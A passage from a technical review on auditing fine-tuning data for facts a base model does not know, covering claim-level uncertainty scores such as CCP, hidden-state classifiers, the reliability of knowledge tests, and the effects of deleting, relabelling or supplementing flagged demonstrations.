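Wu and colleagues flagged every claim whose doubt score was above the 75th percentile for the dataset. This rule flags a quarter of the claims however much the model knows. If the model knew 95% of them, at least four in five flagged claims would be ones it knew. The developer can then delete the flagged claims or, as Wu and colleagues also tried, keep them and list them as uncertain at the end of the answer. A third option is to make them vaguer, for example by changing "She died in 1874" to "She died in the 1870s". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) provides a prompt for this.

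In the last step, a language model merges the remaining claims into readable prose. Newman and colleagues used Llama 3 8B because the two other models they tried tended to drop claims. To test the process, they split texts into claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and merged the ones that remained. Wikipedia should have supported every claim in the results, but it supported only 94.4% for texts by Mistral 7B and 92.7% for texts by Llama 2 7B. They read 20 of the faulty texts and found that merging had added made-up content to five.

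### Claim Conditioned Probability

One way to score a claim is to use the probabilities the model gives to its words, but a low probability doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about what kind of thing to say next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. The paper's Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) is meant to measure only uncertainty about the fact.

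At each word, CCP takes the model's ten most probable words for that position and puts each one in place of the actual word. A natural language inference model compares the two versions. If the new version implies the original, the word counts as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the word makes the same kind of claim with different content. If it does neither, the word starts a different kind of claim, and CCP ignores it. The score is

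CCP(x_j) = Σ_{k ∈ M} P(x_j^k | x_<j) / Σ_{k ∈ M ∪ C} P(x_j^k | x_<j)

Here x_j is the actual word, x_<j is the text before it, and x_j^k are the candidate words. M is the set of candidates that mean the same as x_j, and C is the set of candidates that contradict it.

Suppose a demonstration says that a poet "graduated in law", and the model assigns these invented probabilities after "graduated in":

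| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "law" |
|---|---|---|
| law | 0.24 | Same meaning |
| jurisprudence | 0.06 | Same meaning |
| medicine | 0.10 | Contradiction |
| 1874 | 0.35 | Different kind of claim |
| Vienna | 0.25 | Different kind of claim |

The model gives "law" a probability of only 0.24, mostly because the sentence could have continued with a year or a place. CCP is (0.24 + 0.06) / (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.10) = 0.75, so the model is fairly confident about the subject she studied.

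The doubt score for a whole claim multiplies the scores of its words and subtracts the product from one:

doubt = 1 − Π_j CCP(x_j)

Function words such as "in" score 1. If "graduated" scores 0.96, the doubt about this claim is 1 − 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.28. Each additional content word can raise the doubt but never lower it, so long claims tend to look less familiar than short ones. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried averages and a product adjusted for length, but both worked slightly less well.

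CCP needs no sampled answers. It added 8% to the time Mistral 7B took to write 100 biographies, not counting the time to split them into claims. In biographies by four models, it separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, measured against FactScore's verdicts, which was better than four simpler scores. On a small sample of 100 claims that people checked by hand, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore itself. For one model, about 5% of claims got no score because the program couldn't match them to words in the answer.

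Later tests of CCP gave weaker results. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared claim scores on answers by 16 models in four languages. CCP had the best overall ranking, but about three in ten of the claims with the highest doubt were correct. In one answer with nine claims, only a price was wrong, yet CCP also flagged several correct claims. Even with the best CCP cut-off, chosen after the fact, Wu and colleagues separated true from false claims with only about 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

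In these tests, the models had written the answers themselves, whereas an audit applies CCP to someone else's text, and the model reads everything before the word being scored. If a demonstration gives the poet's birth year as 1833 and her death year as 1874, the model can work out that she died at about 41 without knowing anything about her. A claim's score therefore depends partly on where it appears, which is one of Becker and colleagues' objections. The demonstrator's word may also be missing from the model's ten most probable candidates, in which case the auditor has to add it.

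Becker and colleagues avoid the first problem by asking about each claim separately. A stronger model writes five questions per claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The idea is similar to SliCK's, and the method tests recall more directly than CCP does. But it requires nearly 400,000 sampled answers for their dataset, plus a strong model to write the questions and judge the answers.

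### A classifier on the hidden state

The other way to score a claim is to train a classifier on the model's hidden states. Newman and colleagues gave the model a prompt followed by one claim, took the hidden state *h* at the last token in a middle layer, and calculated

P(supported) = σ(wᵀh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier uses logistic regression. Training sets the weights *w* so that claims supported by a reference text get high probabilities. For example, the filter keeps a claim with wᵀh = 1.2 (probability 0.77) and drops one with wᵀh = −0.4 (probability 0.40). After training, the model only has to process each claim once.

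A simple classifier seems to be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that logistic regression matched or beat twelve more complex designs on paired right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.952. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but its classifiers were trained and tested on the same datasets. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that results from artificial true and false statements carry over poorly to statements a model wrote.

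A high score also doesn't prove that the classifier detects knowledge, because it may partly detect easy questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states were at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the question, such as its category, at predicting whether answers were correct. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the model's output raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions but by less than 0.005 on another task.

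### Human-written or generated text, documents or classifier

Newman and colleagues tested the classifier as a filter on training data. They used chat-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, so this wasn't strictly an audit of base models. The models wrote biographies (7,207 training subjects), plot summaries (2,257) and explanations of medical terms (500).

The training text was either human-written text from Wikipedia or text generated by the model itself, with ten samples per subject. The document filter kept a generated claim if MiniCheck, a small model that checks claims against a text, found support for it in the Wikipedia article. Human-written claims passed this filter automatically. The classifier filter kept claims that a classifier predicted to be supported. This classifier was trained on a few hundred other subjects, with MiniCheck's outputs as labels. If no claim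 about a subject survived, a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [subject]" replaced the answer.

The classifier usually rejected more claims than the document filter, which would have made its training texts shorter. To prevent this, the researchers found which of the four combinations of text and filter kept the fewest claims about each subject, and cut the others to that number. They also trained a control on the same number of generated claims, chosen at random. The table gives factuality, the percentage of claims in the tuned models' answers that MiniCheck found supported, averaged over three runs.

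| Domain and model | Untuned | Human-written | Human-written, classifier | Generated, random | Generated, documents | Generated, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
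| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The most relevant comparison for an audit is between the two columns for human-written text. The experiment treats all of that text as true, so the classifier couldn't help by removing falsehoods. It still raised factuality by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the classifier for Llama 2 rejected every human-written claim, which left nothing to train on.

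This supports the idea that true but unfamiliar claims do harm, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers shortened the unfiltered text by keeping its first few claims, but shortened the filtered text by keeping the claims that the classifier rated highest. Wikipedia biographies usually open with exact dates of birth and death, which models often don't know, so the claims kept from the unfiltered text may have been unusually hard. Randomly chosen human-written claims would have been a better control, but the researchers sampled randomly only from generated text.

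Generated text did better than human-written text in every row when both had the same filter. In six of the nine rows, even randomly selected generated claims did better than the human-written text, although most of the untuned models' claims had failed MiniCheck's test. Newman and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar truths did more damage than the model's own mistakes. But they trained on the human-written text for ten times as many steps, because it had one text per subject and the generated data had ten. Unknown facts tend to do most of their harm late in training, so the extra steps may explain part of the gap.

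On generated text, the classifier beat the document filter by up to 8 points, although it let more errors into the training data. MiniCheck found support for 85.6% of the claims in the classifier's Mistral biographies, compared with 100% by definition for the document filter. On short trivia questions, the document filter did slightly better for both models tested. This may be because a long answer leaves open which facts to include, while a trivia question requires a particular one.

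The gains also carried over between domains. Mistral trained on classifier-filtered plots scored 68.6% on biographies, although it refused to write 44.5% of them.

### How many correct claims remain

Factuality is a percentage, so a model can improve it by writing less. The untuned Mistral wrote about 63 claims per biography and almost never refused. After training on generated text with the classifier filter, it wrote about 10 and refused 29% of the time. Multiplying factuality by the number of claims and by the share of requests answered gives a rough count of what a reader gets per request:

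| Mistral biographies | Claims per answer | Refusals | Supported claims per request | Unsupported claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Human-written | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Human-written, classifier | 10.6 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Generated, random | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Generated, documents | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Generated, classifier | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

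With the classifier filter on generated text, the model gives about 70% fewer supported claims and 96% fewer unsupported ones. When it does answer, it gives about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones, compared with 19 supported and 44 unsupported from the untuned model. This makes the biography much more trustworthy but also much shorter.

The model trained on randomly selected claims, with the same limit on their number, wrote 12.5 claims per answer and refused 28.5% of requests. The limit therefore accounts for about 96% of the fall in length and nearly all of the rise in refusals. It also accounts for about half of the gain in factuality (24 of 47 points), so the choice of claims can explain only the other half.

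But the limit itself depended on the filters, because the strictest of the four combinations set the number of claims for each subject. If it left none, every version presumably got a refusal, so even the random selection may have taught the model to refuse on unfamiliar subjects. A developer who used the classifier without a length limit would probably get longer answers, but Newman and colleagues don't report how long or how accurate they would be. Using internal signals doesn't have to shorten answers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a model trained with such signals as a reward made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

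The remaining claims were also less informative. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the classifier kept the claim that he published books, while the document filter kept the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Two annotators rated 100 biographies from the most factual Mistral model on a scale from 0 (nothing useful) to 2 (many details). The average was 0.95, or 1.15 excluding refusals. One biography that scored 0 said only that "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work". Both facts count as supported, so the table overstates how much a reader learns.

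### One verifier as teacher and examiner

MiniCheck filtered the generated claims, labelled the classifier's training data and graded the final answers. It agreed with human labels on 83.1% of about 3,000 claims, close to GPT-4o's 84.3%, so roughly one verdict in six was wrong. If MiniCheck tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the classifier can learn to keep such claims and the tuned model can learn to write them. MiniCheck would then accept them in the final test too, inflating the measured gain.

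The shared verifier doesn't easily explain why the classifier beat the document filter, because that filter used MiniCheck's verdicts directly. MiniCheck also sometimes rejects true claims that are vague, which counts against the classifier because it favours vague claims. The two annotators rated only the level of detail, so measuring the effect of the shared verifier would require grading the answers for accuracy with a different verifier or by hand.

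The labels also pose a problem for an audit because they show whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is within the model's knowledge. The two often coincide in text the model generated, because a model's output tends to be correct on subjects within its knowledge. They differ in human-written demonstrations, where nearly every claim is true, including those outside the model's knowledge that the auditor wants to find. The Llama 2 classifier that rejected all the human-written biographies shows how severe this problem can be. Labels from repeated questioning, like those for the P(IK) predictor, would avoid it.

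### Confident errors

A model may also be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the name and the city often occur together. The paper contrasts this with a guess about Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no information.

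To separate errors driven by an association with the subject from other errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others. A classifier on the last token's hidden state distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for association-driven errors was only 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. The hidden state seems to show whether the model is drawing on stored information, whether or not that information is true.

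These errors are most common in answers about popular subjects. They made up 14% of answers and nearly a third of errors in the most popular of three groups, but only 1% of answers in the least popular. A classifier filter could therefore work well on obscure people and still pass false claims about famous ones. Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions, so the rates in long answers may differ.

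If the model generated the text, both CCP and the classifier can pass a confident error, and training then reinforces it. CCP should do better on a human-written demonstration. Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gave a different figure for dark matter, so it would probably assign the demonstration's 85% a low probability, and CCP would flag the claim. It is harder to predict how a classifier would treat a true claim that contradicts the model's consistent answer, and Cheang and colleagues tested only the models' own answers. For generated text, a developer could keep only the claims that pass both the document filter and the classifier, although Newman and colleagues didn't train a model on data filtered both ways.

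## How far the knowledge tests can be trusted

All these tests infer what a model knows from its answers, token probabilities or hidden states. Nobody has an independent list of the facts a model holds, so researchers can't check the results directly. Instead, they look at the model's later behaviour or compare one test with another. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, checked that fine-tuned models still failed on questions classed as Unknown. But a model would also keep failing on a question if it held the answer and couldn't produce it. Two tests can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, a classifier may repeat the errors of the verifier that labelled its training data.

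In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct check. They asked three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times, and separated the questions a model always got right from those it never got right. They then found other prompts under which the models got some of the first group wrong, and tried to correct the errors in both groups by steering. Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states that points from its typical wrong answers towards its typical right ones. It supplies no outside facts, so it should correct an answer only if the model already has the fact.

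Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the sorting into known and unknown on average, but it can't confirm that any particular question was sorted correctly. Steering failed on about four in five errors even when the model had earlier given the right answer six times out of six, so its failure on any one question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

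### Six tests on the same questions

If a test measures knowledge, a typo in the question shouldn't change the result, and two tests of the same model should mostly agree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) checked both in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, a study from LMU Munich. They applied six tests to instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU and from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A test "rejects" a question if it indicates that the model doesn't know the answer. The table gives the share of 1,000 questions that each test rejected for Mistral 7B.

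| The test rejects a question if | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| the model's answer has a low probability | 23% | 54% |
| the model states low confidence in its answer | 50% | 99% |
| a classifier on the hidden state predicts an error | 63% | 99% |
| the model, asked to review its answer, calls it wrong | 49% | 44% |
| the model says it needs more information | 14% | 6% |
| the model picks an added option, "None of the above" | 6% | 7% |

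The researchers then changed the prompts in four ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows. They added spaces, introduced a typo, reordered the answer options, or put one easy solved example, such as 2 + 2, before the question.

To compare two runs, let R_1 and R_2 be the sets of questions that each run rejected, and A_1 and A_2 the sets that each accepted. The overlaps are

O_rej = |R_1 ∩ R_2| / |R_1 ∪ R_2| and O_acc = |A_1 ∩ A_2| / |A_1 ∪ A_2|

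The main score for a single test is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, 2 · O_rej · O_acc / (O_rej + O_acc), which is low if either overlap is low. To compare two different tests, Zhao and colleagues mostly report the share of questions on which both gave the same verdict.

On MMLU, for the three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the main score ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 after the first three changes and from 0.04 to 0.97 after adding a solved example. The 0.04 came from Mistral on the test that asks whether the model needs more information. This test rejected 140 of the 1,000 questions with the original prompt, but between 1 and 10 with a solved example, depending on the example. The example ended by answering "No" to the question about needing more information, and Mistral probably copied that answer.

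A test is a bad measure of knowledge if one easy example can make it reject almost no questions. But the score of 0.04 makes the verdicts look more random than they were, since the two runs gave the same verdict on 79% of the questions. Even if every question rejected in the second run had been among the original 140, the average score would have been only about 0.08.

Unequal rejection rates explain the lowest agreement between tests even more fully. On HellaSwag, the stated-confidence test rejected 994 questions for Mistral, the "None of the above" test rejected 68, and the two agreed on 7%. Those totals meant that agreement had to fall between 6.2% and 7.4%, whichever questions each test rejected. On MMLU, the same two tests agreed on 54% of questions. Their rejection rates allowed at most 57%, and unrelated verdicts would have given about 50%. The 7% agreement therefore shows that the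 tests set very different thresholds for counting a question as known, but it is almost no evidence of whether they would rank the questions in a similar order.

The cut-offs used to reach a verdict were often arbitrary. Three of the tests turn a score into a verdict with a cut-off or classifier fitted on 1,000 other questions, and some cut-offs came out as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced such extreme values with 0.5, the stated-confidence test's score after reordering the options rose from 0.05 to 0.48, but the share of identical verdicts stayed at 79%.

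Some of the instability was real, though. The test in which Mistral reviews its own answer rejected about half the MMLU questions whether or not the options were reordered, so unequal rejection rates can't explain its score of 0.46. Its verdict stayed the same after reordering on 63% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test also failed to separate the questions Mistral got right from those it got wrong. Mistral was right on 51% of the questions the test accepted and 49% of those it rejected.

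Stable verdicts don't guarantee a good test either. The answer-probability test on Mistral had the highest consistency score, 0.97, after a solved example was added, but the model changed its answer to about a third of the questions that both runs accepted. Verdicts weren't reliably more consistent with larger models, and for some tests they were less consistent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 3-billion-parameter one.

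Not all of this applies to an audit. Audits of demonstrations rarely have answer options to reorder. Three of the six tests also depend on the model following an instruction about its own answer, which a base model may do even less reliably. None of the six tests samples many answers and compares them with a reference, as SliCK does. The problem with cut-offs applies fully, since every audit has to turn a score into a decision. The effect of solved examples also applies, since base models usually need them to answer at all.

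In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more natural, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that small changes matter, because they compared overall distributions of scores. A model could get 100 facts wrong that it had right under the first wording, get 100 others right instead, and show no difference. An auditor who deletes individual examples needs to know whether a model misses the same facts under both wordings.

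### Facts a model holds but doesn't produce

Repeated sampling can't find a fact that the model never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

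The researchers then added the reference answer to the list of sampled ones and scored every candidate. They defined knowledge of a question as the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

K depends on the scoring method. One method used the probability of the model generating the answer, and another used P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. A third used a linear classifier on the hidden state. The classifier gave a higher K than any score based on the model's output. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

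For 9% of all questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, yet the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. These were about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. The 9% falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier still ranked "Volvo Buses" first. An audit that required the exact reference answer would label this fact unknown.

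The example also suggests some caution about the 9%. There were only four distinct wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put the right answer above all of them one time in five. Questions about authors or spouses probably draw many more wrong names, so the right answer is less likely to rank first by chance. A high rank also shows only that the model can recognize the right answer, not that it can recall it.

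In *Inside-Out*, P(True) ranked candidate answers better than the other output-based scores in every comparison, though it did poorly against SliCK. The two results are compatible because *Inside-Out* compared only answers to the same question, while an audit with one cut-off for all questions needs scores that are comparable across questions. An auditor could also use P(True) to compare answers to the same question, by checking whether the model scores the demonstration's answer above its own sampled answers.

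### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. The model counted as knowing the fact only if it also answered four questions about it without the passage, getting each one right in more than half of eight attempts. Two questions asked for one half of the fact and two for the other, for instance where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

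The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Small models mostly lacked the facts. Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of the facts with 1 billion parameters and on 23% with 27 billion. When a test labels a fact "unknown", a very small model therefore probably lacks it, but a large model may well have stored it.

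Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as not known after one failure in four questions. If a model passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, independently, it would fail at least one of them for a quarter of the facts. The storage test may also be too easy, because a hundred words of context can help a model guess. Even so, luck wouldn't explain why recall failed more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it directly recalled 85% of the stored facts in the first group and 63% in the second. Most of the examples an audit flags are also about obscure subjects.

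Models can recall some of these facts if they reason before answering, even when the question, such as where a band played, requires no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question in each mode. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to more questions in both question sets. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled at some sample sizes.

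Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The rest of the benefit came mostly from recalling related facts. A short list of facts taken from the reasoning, with statements of the answer removed, recovered most of the gain when the model answered without reasoning. False facts in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

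Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This difference is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. Their default reasoning may not be the best available, since reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

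Base models usually have no such reasoning mode, but a demonstration can prime them in a similar way. When the model reaches the sixth claim about a poet, the first five may help it recall a fact that it couldn't give in reply to an isolated question. They may also let it work out an answer it hasn't stored. It is therefore hard to say whether testing each claim with the preceding text is fairer than testing it alone.

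It's also unclear whether a demonstration that states a hidden fact does harm. A model that practically never produces the fact will learn to imitate a confident answer it couldn't have given on its own, so by the imitation argument the example counts as unknown. But strengthening a stored fact may disturb other stored facts less than adding a new one. WeaklyKnown examples did less damage than Unknown ones, and hidden facts might fall between the two. Neither *Inside-Out* nor Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hidden facts to test this.

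### Wrong answers to known questions

Failed recall can also look exactly like a firm false belief. Simhi and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it gave the right answer six times out of six after three solved examples. They then asked again with one solved example and a different introduction. Some introductions requested accurate answers, and others imitated a nervous user or described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked it to be truthful and accurate.

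Exact matching may have marked a few correct answers as wrong, but probably not many. When the researchers read 40 answers classed as wrong, only one was essentially correct.

Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on known questions with high confidence, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of confidence. Confident errors were also more likely than errors in general to recur when the prompt changed. On one question set, two prompts had an average of 41% of Mistral's most confident errors in common, compared with 14% for random samples of its errors.

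An auditor who uses a single prompt could therefore sample 100 answers, get the same wrong answer nearly every time, and conclude that the model doesn't know a fact it would state correctly if the prompt began differently. Testing with more prompts would help in a way that drawing more samples from the same prompt wouldn't, though it would help less than it does for hesitant errors.

### How many flagged examples are false unknowns?

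Suppose a dataset has 10,000 demonstrations, and the base model truly doesn't know the content of 2,000. A test flags 80% of these and 15% of the other 8,000:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unknown | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Known | 1,200 | 6,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,800 | 7,200 | 10,000 |

The test classifies 84% of demonstrations correctly, but 1,200 of the 2,800 it flags as unknown, or 43%, are actually known to the model. Deleting everything flagged would cut the share of unknown demonstrations from 20% to 5.6%, but it would also remove 15% of the known ones.

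The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how much the model knows. If 500 of the 10,000 demonstrations were unknown, the same test would flag 400 of them and 1,425 known ones, so 78% of the flags would be wrong. If 5,000 were unknown, 16% of the flags would be wrong. The test's flags therefore become less reliable as base models improve, unless the test also wrongly flags a smaller share of known demonstrations.

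In a real audit, the auditor sees only the bottom row of the table, with its 2,800 flags, and has to estimate how many are mistaken.

### Checks on an audit

Running the test again with new prompts shows which verdicts depend on the wording. The auditor should also repeat it once with the old prompts to measure how many grades change through sampling alone, since only changes beyond that number are due to the wording. The auditor then needs a rule for combining the results. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, counted a fact as known if the model produced it in response to any of three prompts, to avoid marking known facts as unknown. Calderon and colleagues required success on all four of their questions.

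A test that requires a right answer to any of three prompts can give the opposite result from one that requires right answers to all of four. If a model answers correctly with 60% of prompts, and the prompts are independent, it passes the first test 94% of the time and the second 13% of the time. The first test keeps more good examples but also accepts more lucky guesses. Recording the share of prompts that succeeded keeps more information than recording a pass or fail on either test.

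Using a second test and keeping only the demonstrations that both tests flag can reduce false flags. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 1,280 of the unknown demonstrations and 180 of the known ones, so 12% of the shared flags would be wrong. Requiring both flags would miss 720 unknown demonstrations. But real tests share causes of error, such as hidden knowledge and unusual names in the reference answers. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false flags, 32% of the shared flags would be wrong.

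To avoid the problem with the LMU figures, the auditor should set both tests to flag the same number of demonstrations before measuring their overlap. The auditor should also compare raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The two independent tests in this example would agree on 73% of demonstrations, but two tests that each flagged 28% at random would agree on 60%.

Checking a sample by hand can catch mistakes that the two tests share. For each sampled demonstration, a person can read the model's answers, look for synonyms and differences in detail, and try a few new questions or a passage that leads up to the fact. If 43 of 100 randomly chosen flagged examples turn out to be false unknowns, the true number among all 2,800 is probably between 900 and 1,500. The auditor should also sample passed examples, and more of them, because mistakes are rarer among them. If 6 of 100 turn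 out to be missed unknowns, the true number among all 7,200 could be anywhere from about 150 to 900.

Questions about invented people are an easy extra check on guessing. The model can't know these people's occupations or birthplaces, so any match between its answer and an arbitrarily assigned "correct" one is luck. The assigned answers should be as varied as those in the real data.

Hand-checking can correct the estimated number of errors, but it can't find them all. Even a careful person may fail to draw out a fact the model has learned, so the count of facts wrongly marked as unknown is a minimum.

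Finally, the auditor should repeat the analysis at several cut-offs. These invented figures extend the same example:

| Cut-off | Unknown flagged | Known flagged | False unknowns among flags | Unknown share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags few | 1,200 (60%) | 400 (5%) | 25% | 9.5% |
| Flags more | 1,600 (80%) | 1,200 (15%) | 43% | 5.6% |
| Flags most | 1,900 (95%) | 3,200 (40%) | 63% | 2.0% |

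A developer who wants to delete examples from a large dataset might accept the cut-off in the middle row or even the last. One who plans to replace each flagged answer with "I don't know" should prefer the first, because each answer wrongly flagged as unknown would train the model to deny knowledge it has. If a dataset looks mostly unknown at one cut-off and mostly known at the next, the auditor should report that range instead of a single percentage.

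## Removing, relabelling or replacing what the model does not know

Once an audit has flagged demonstrations, the developer can delete them, change their answers to "I don't know", add the missing facts to their prompts, give them less weight in training, or replace their answers with ones the base model wrote. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried deletion, relabelling and adding facts on the same flagged examples, as part of a procedure they call Knowledge Consistent Alignment (KCA).

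### Three multiple-choice questions per instruction

KCA tests the base model with a short exam on the knowledge that the instruction calls for, instead of sampling answers to the instruction itself. A stronger model, GPT-3.5, writes the exam.

GPT-3.5 first classifies each instruction by whether it needs outside knowledge, as a factual question does and a request to rewrite a text usually doesn't. For each instruction that needs outside knowledge, GPT-3.5 writes a reference text containing the relevant facts, then three questions about that text with four options each. The base model's answer to a question is the option it gives the highest probability.

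One example is a request for help training GPT-2 in PyTorch with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An older base model may know GPT-2 and PyTorch well but never have encountered DPO. The model's answers to three questions about DPO are much easier to mark than ten sampled tutorials.

The pass mark is unclear. Wan and colleagues write that a model passes if it answers "more than two questions correctly", which means all three. But they also give the threshold as an accuracy of 0.67, which looks like two thirds rounded up and suggests that two right answers are enough. A model that guesses at random gets all three right with probability (1/4)³, or 1.6%, and at least two right with probability 3 · (1/4)² · (3/4) + (1/4)³, or 15.6%.

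The stricter rule lets through fewer guesses but flags more of what the model knows. Suppose a model knows a topic well enough to answer each question correctly 90% of the time:

| Rule | Guessing model passes | Knowledgeable model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 1.6% | 27.1% |
| At least two right | 15.6% | 2.8% |

The strict rule would wrongly label more than a quarter of such topics as unknown. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which rule the researchers used.

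The exam also tests knowledge of the topic rather than of the demonstration itself. GPT-3.5 writes the reference text from the instruction, so the demonstration may contain an obscure date that neither the text nor the questions mention. If the reference text is wrong, the answer key is wrong too. Still, the audit ranked the base models sensibly. It flagged the most examples (about 30% of the dataset) for Pythia 7B, which was pre-trained on much less data than the other two 7B models, Llama 2 and Mistral. It flagged fewer for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B.

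### Deletion, refusal and added text

Each model trained for three epochs on 70,000 instructions with answers. For the refusal treatment, the researchers replaced each flagged answer with "I don't know the factual information required to answer this instruction". For the added-text treatment, which they call open-book tuning, they kept the answer and added GPT-3.5's reference text to the prompt.

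One of the tests was a random sample of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Treatment of flagged examples | Hallucination rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 6.93 |
| Deletion | 54.3% | 6.92 |
| Refusal | 49.2% | 4.95 |
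| Reference text added | 59.0% | 6.87 |

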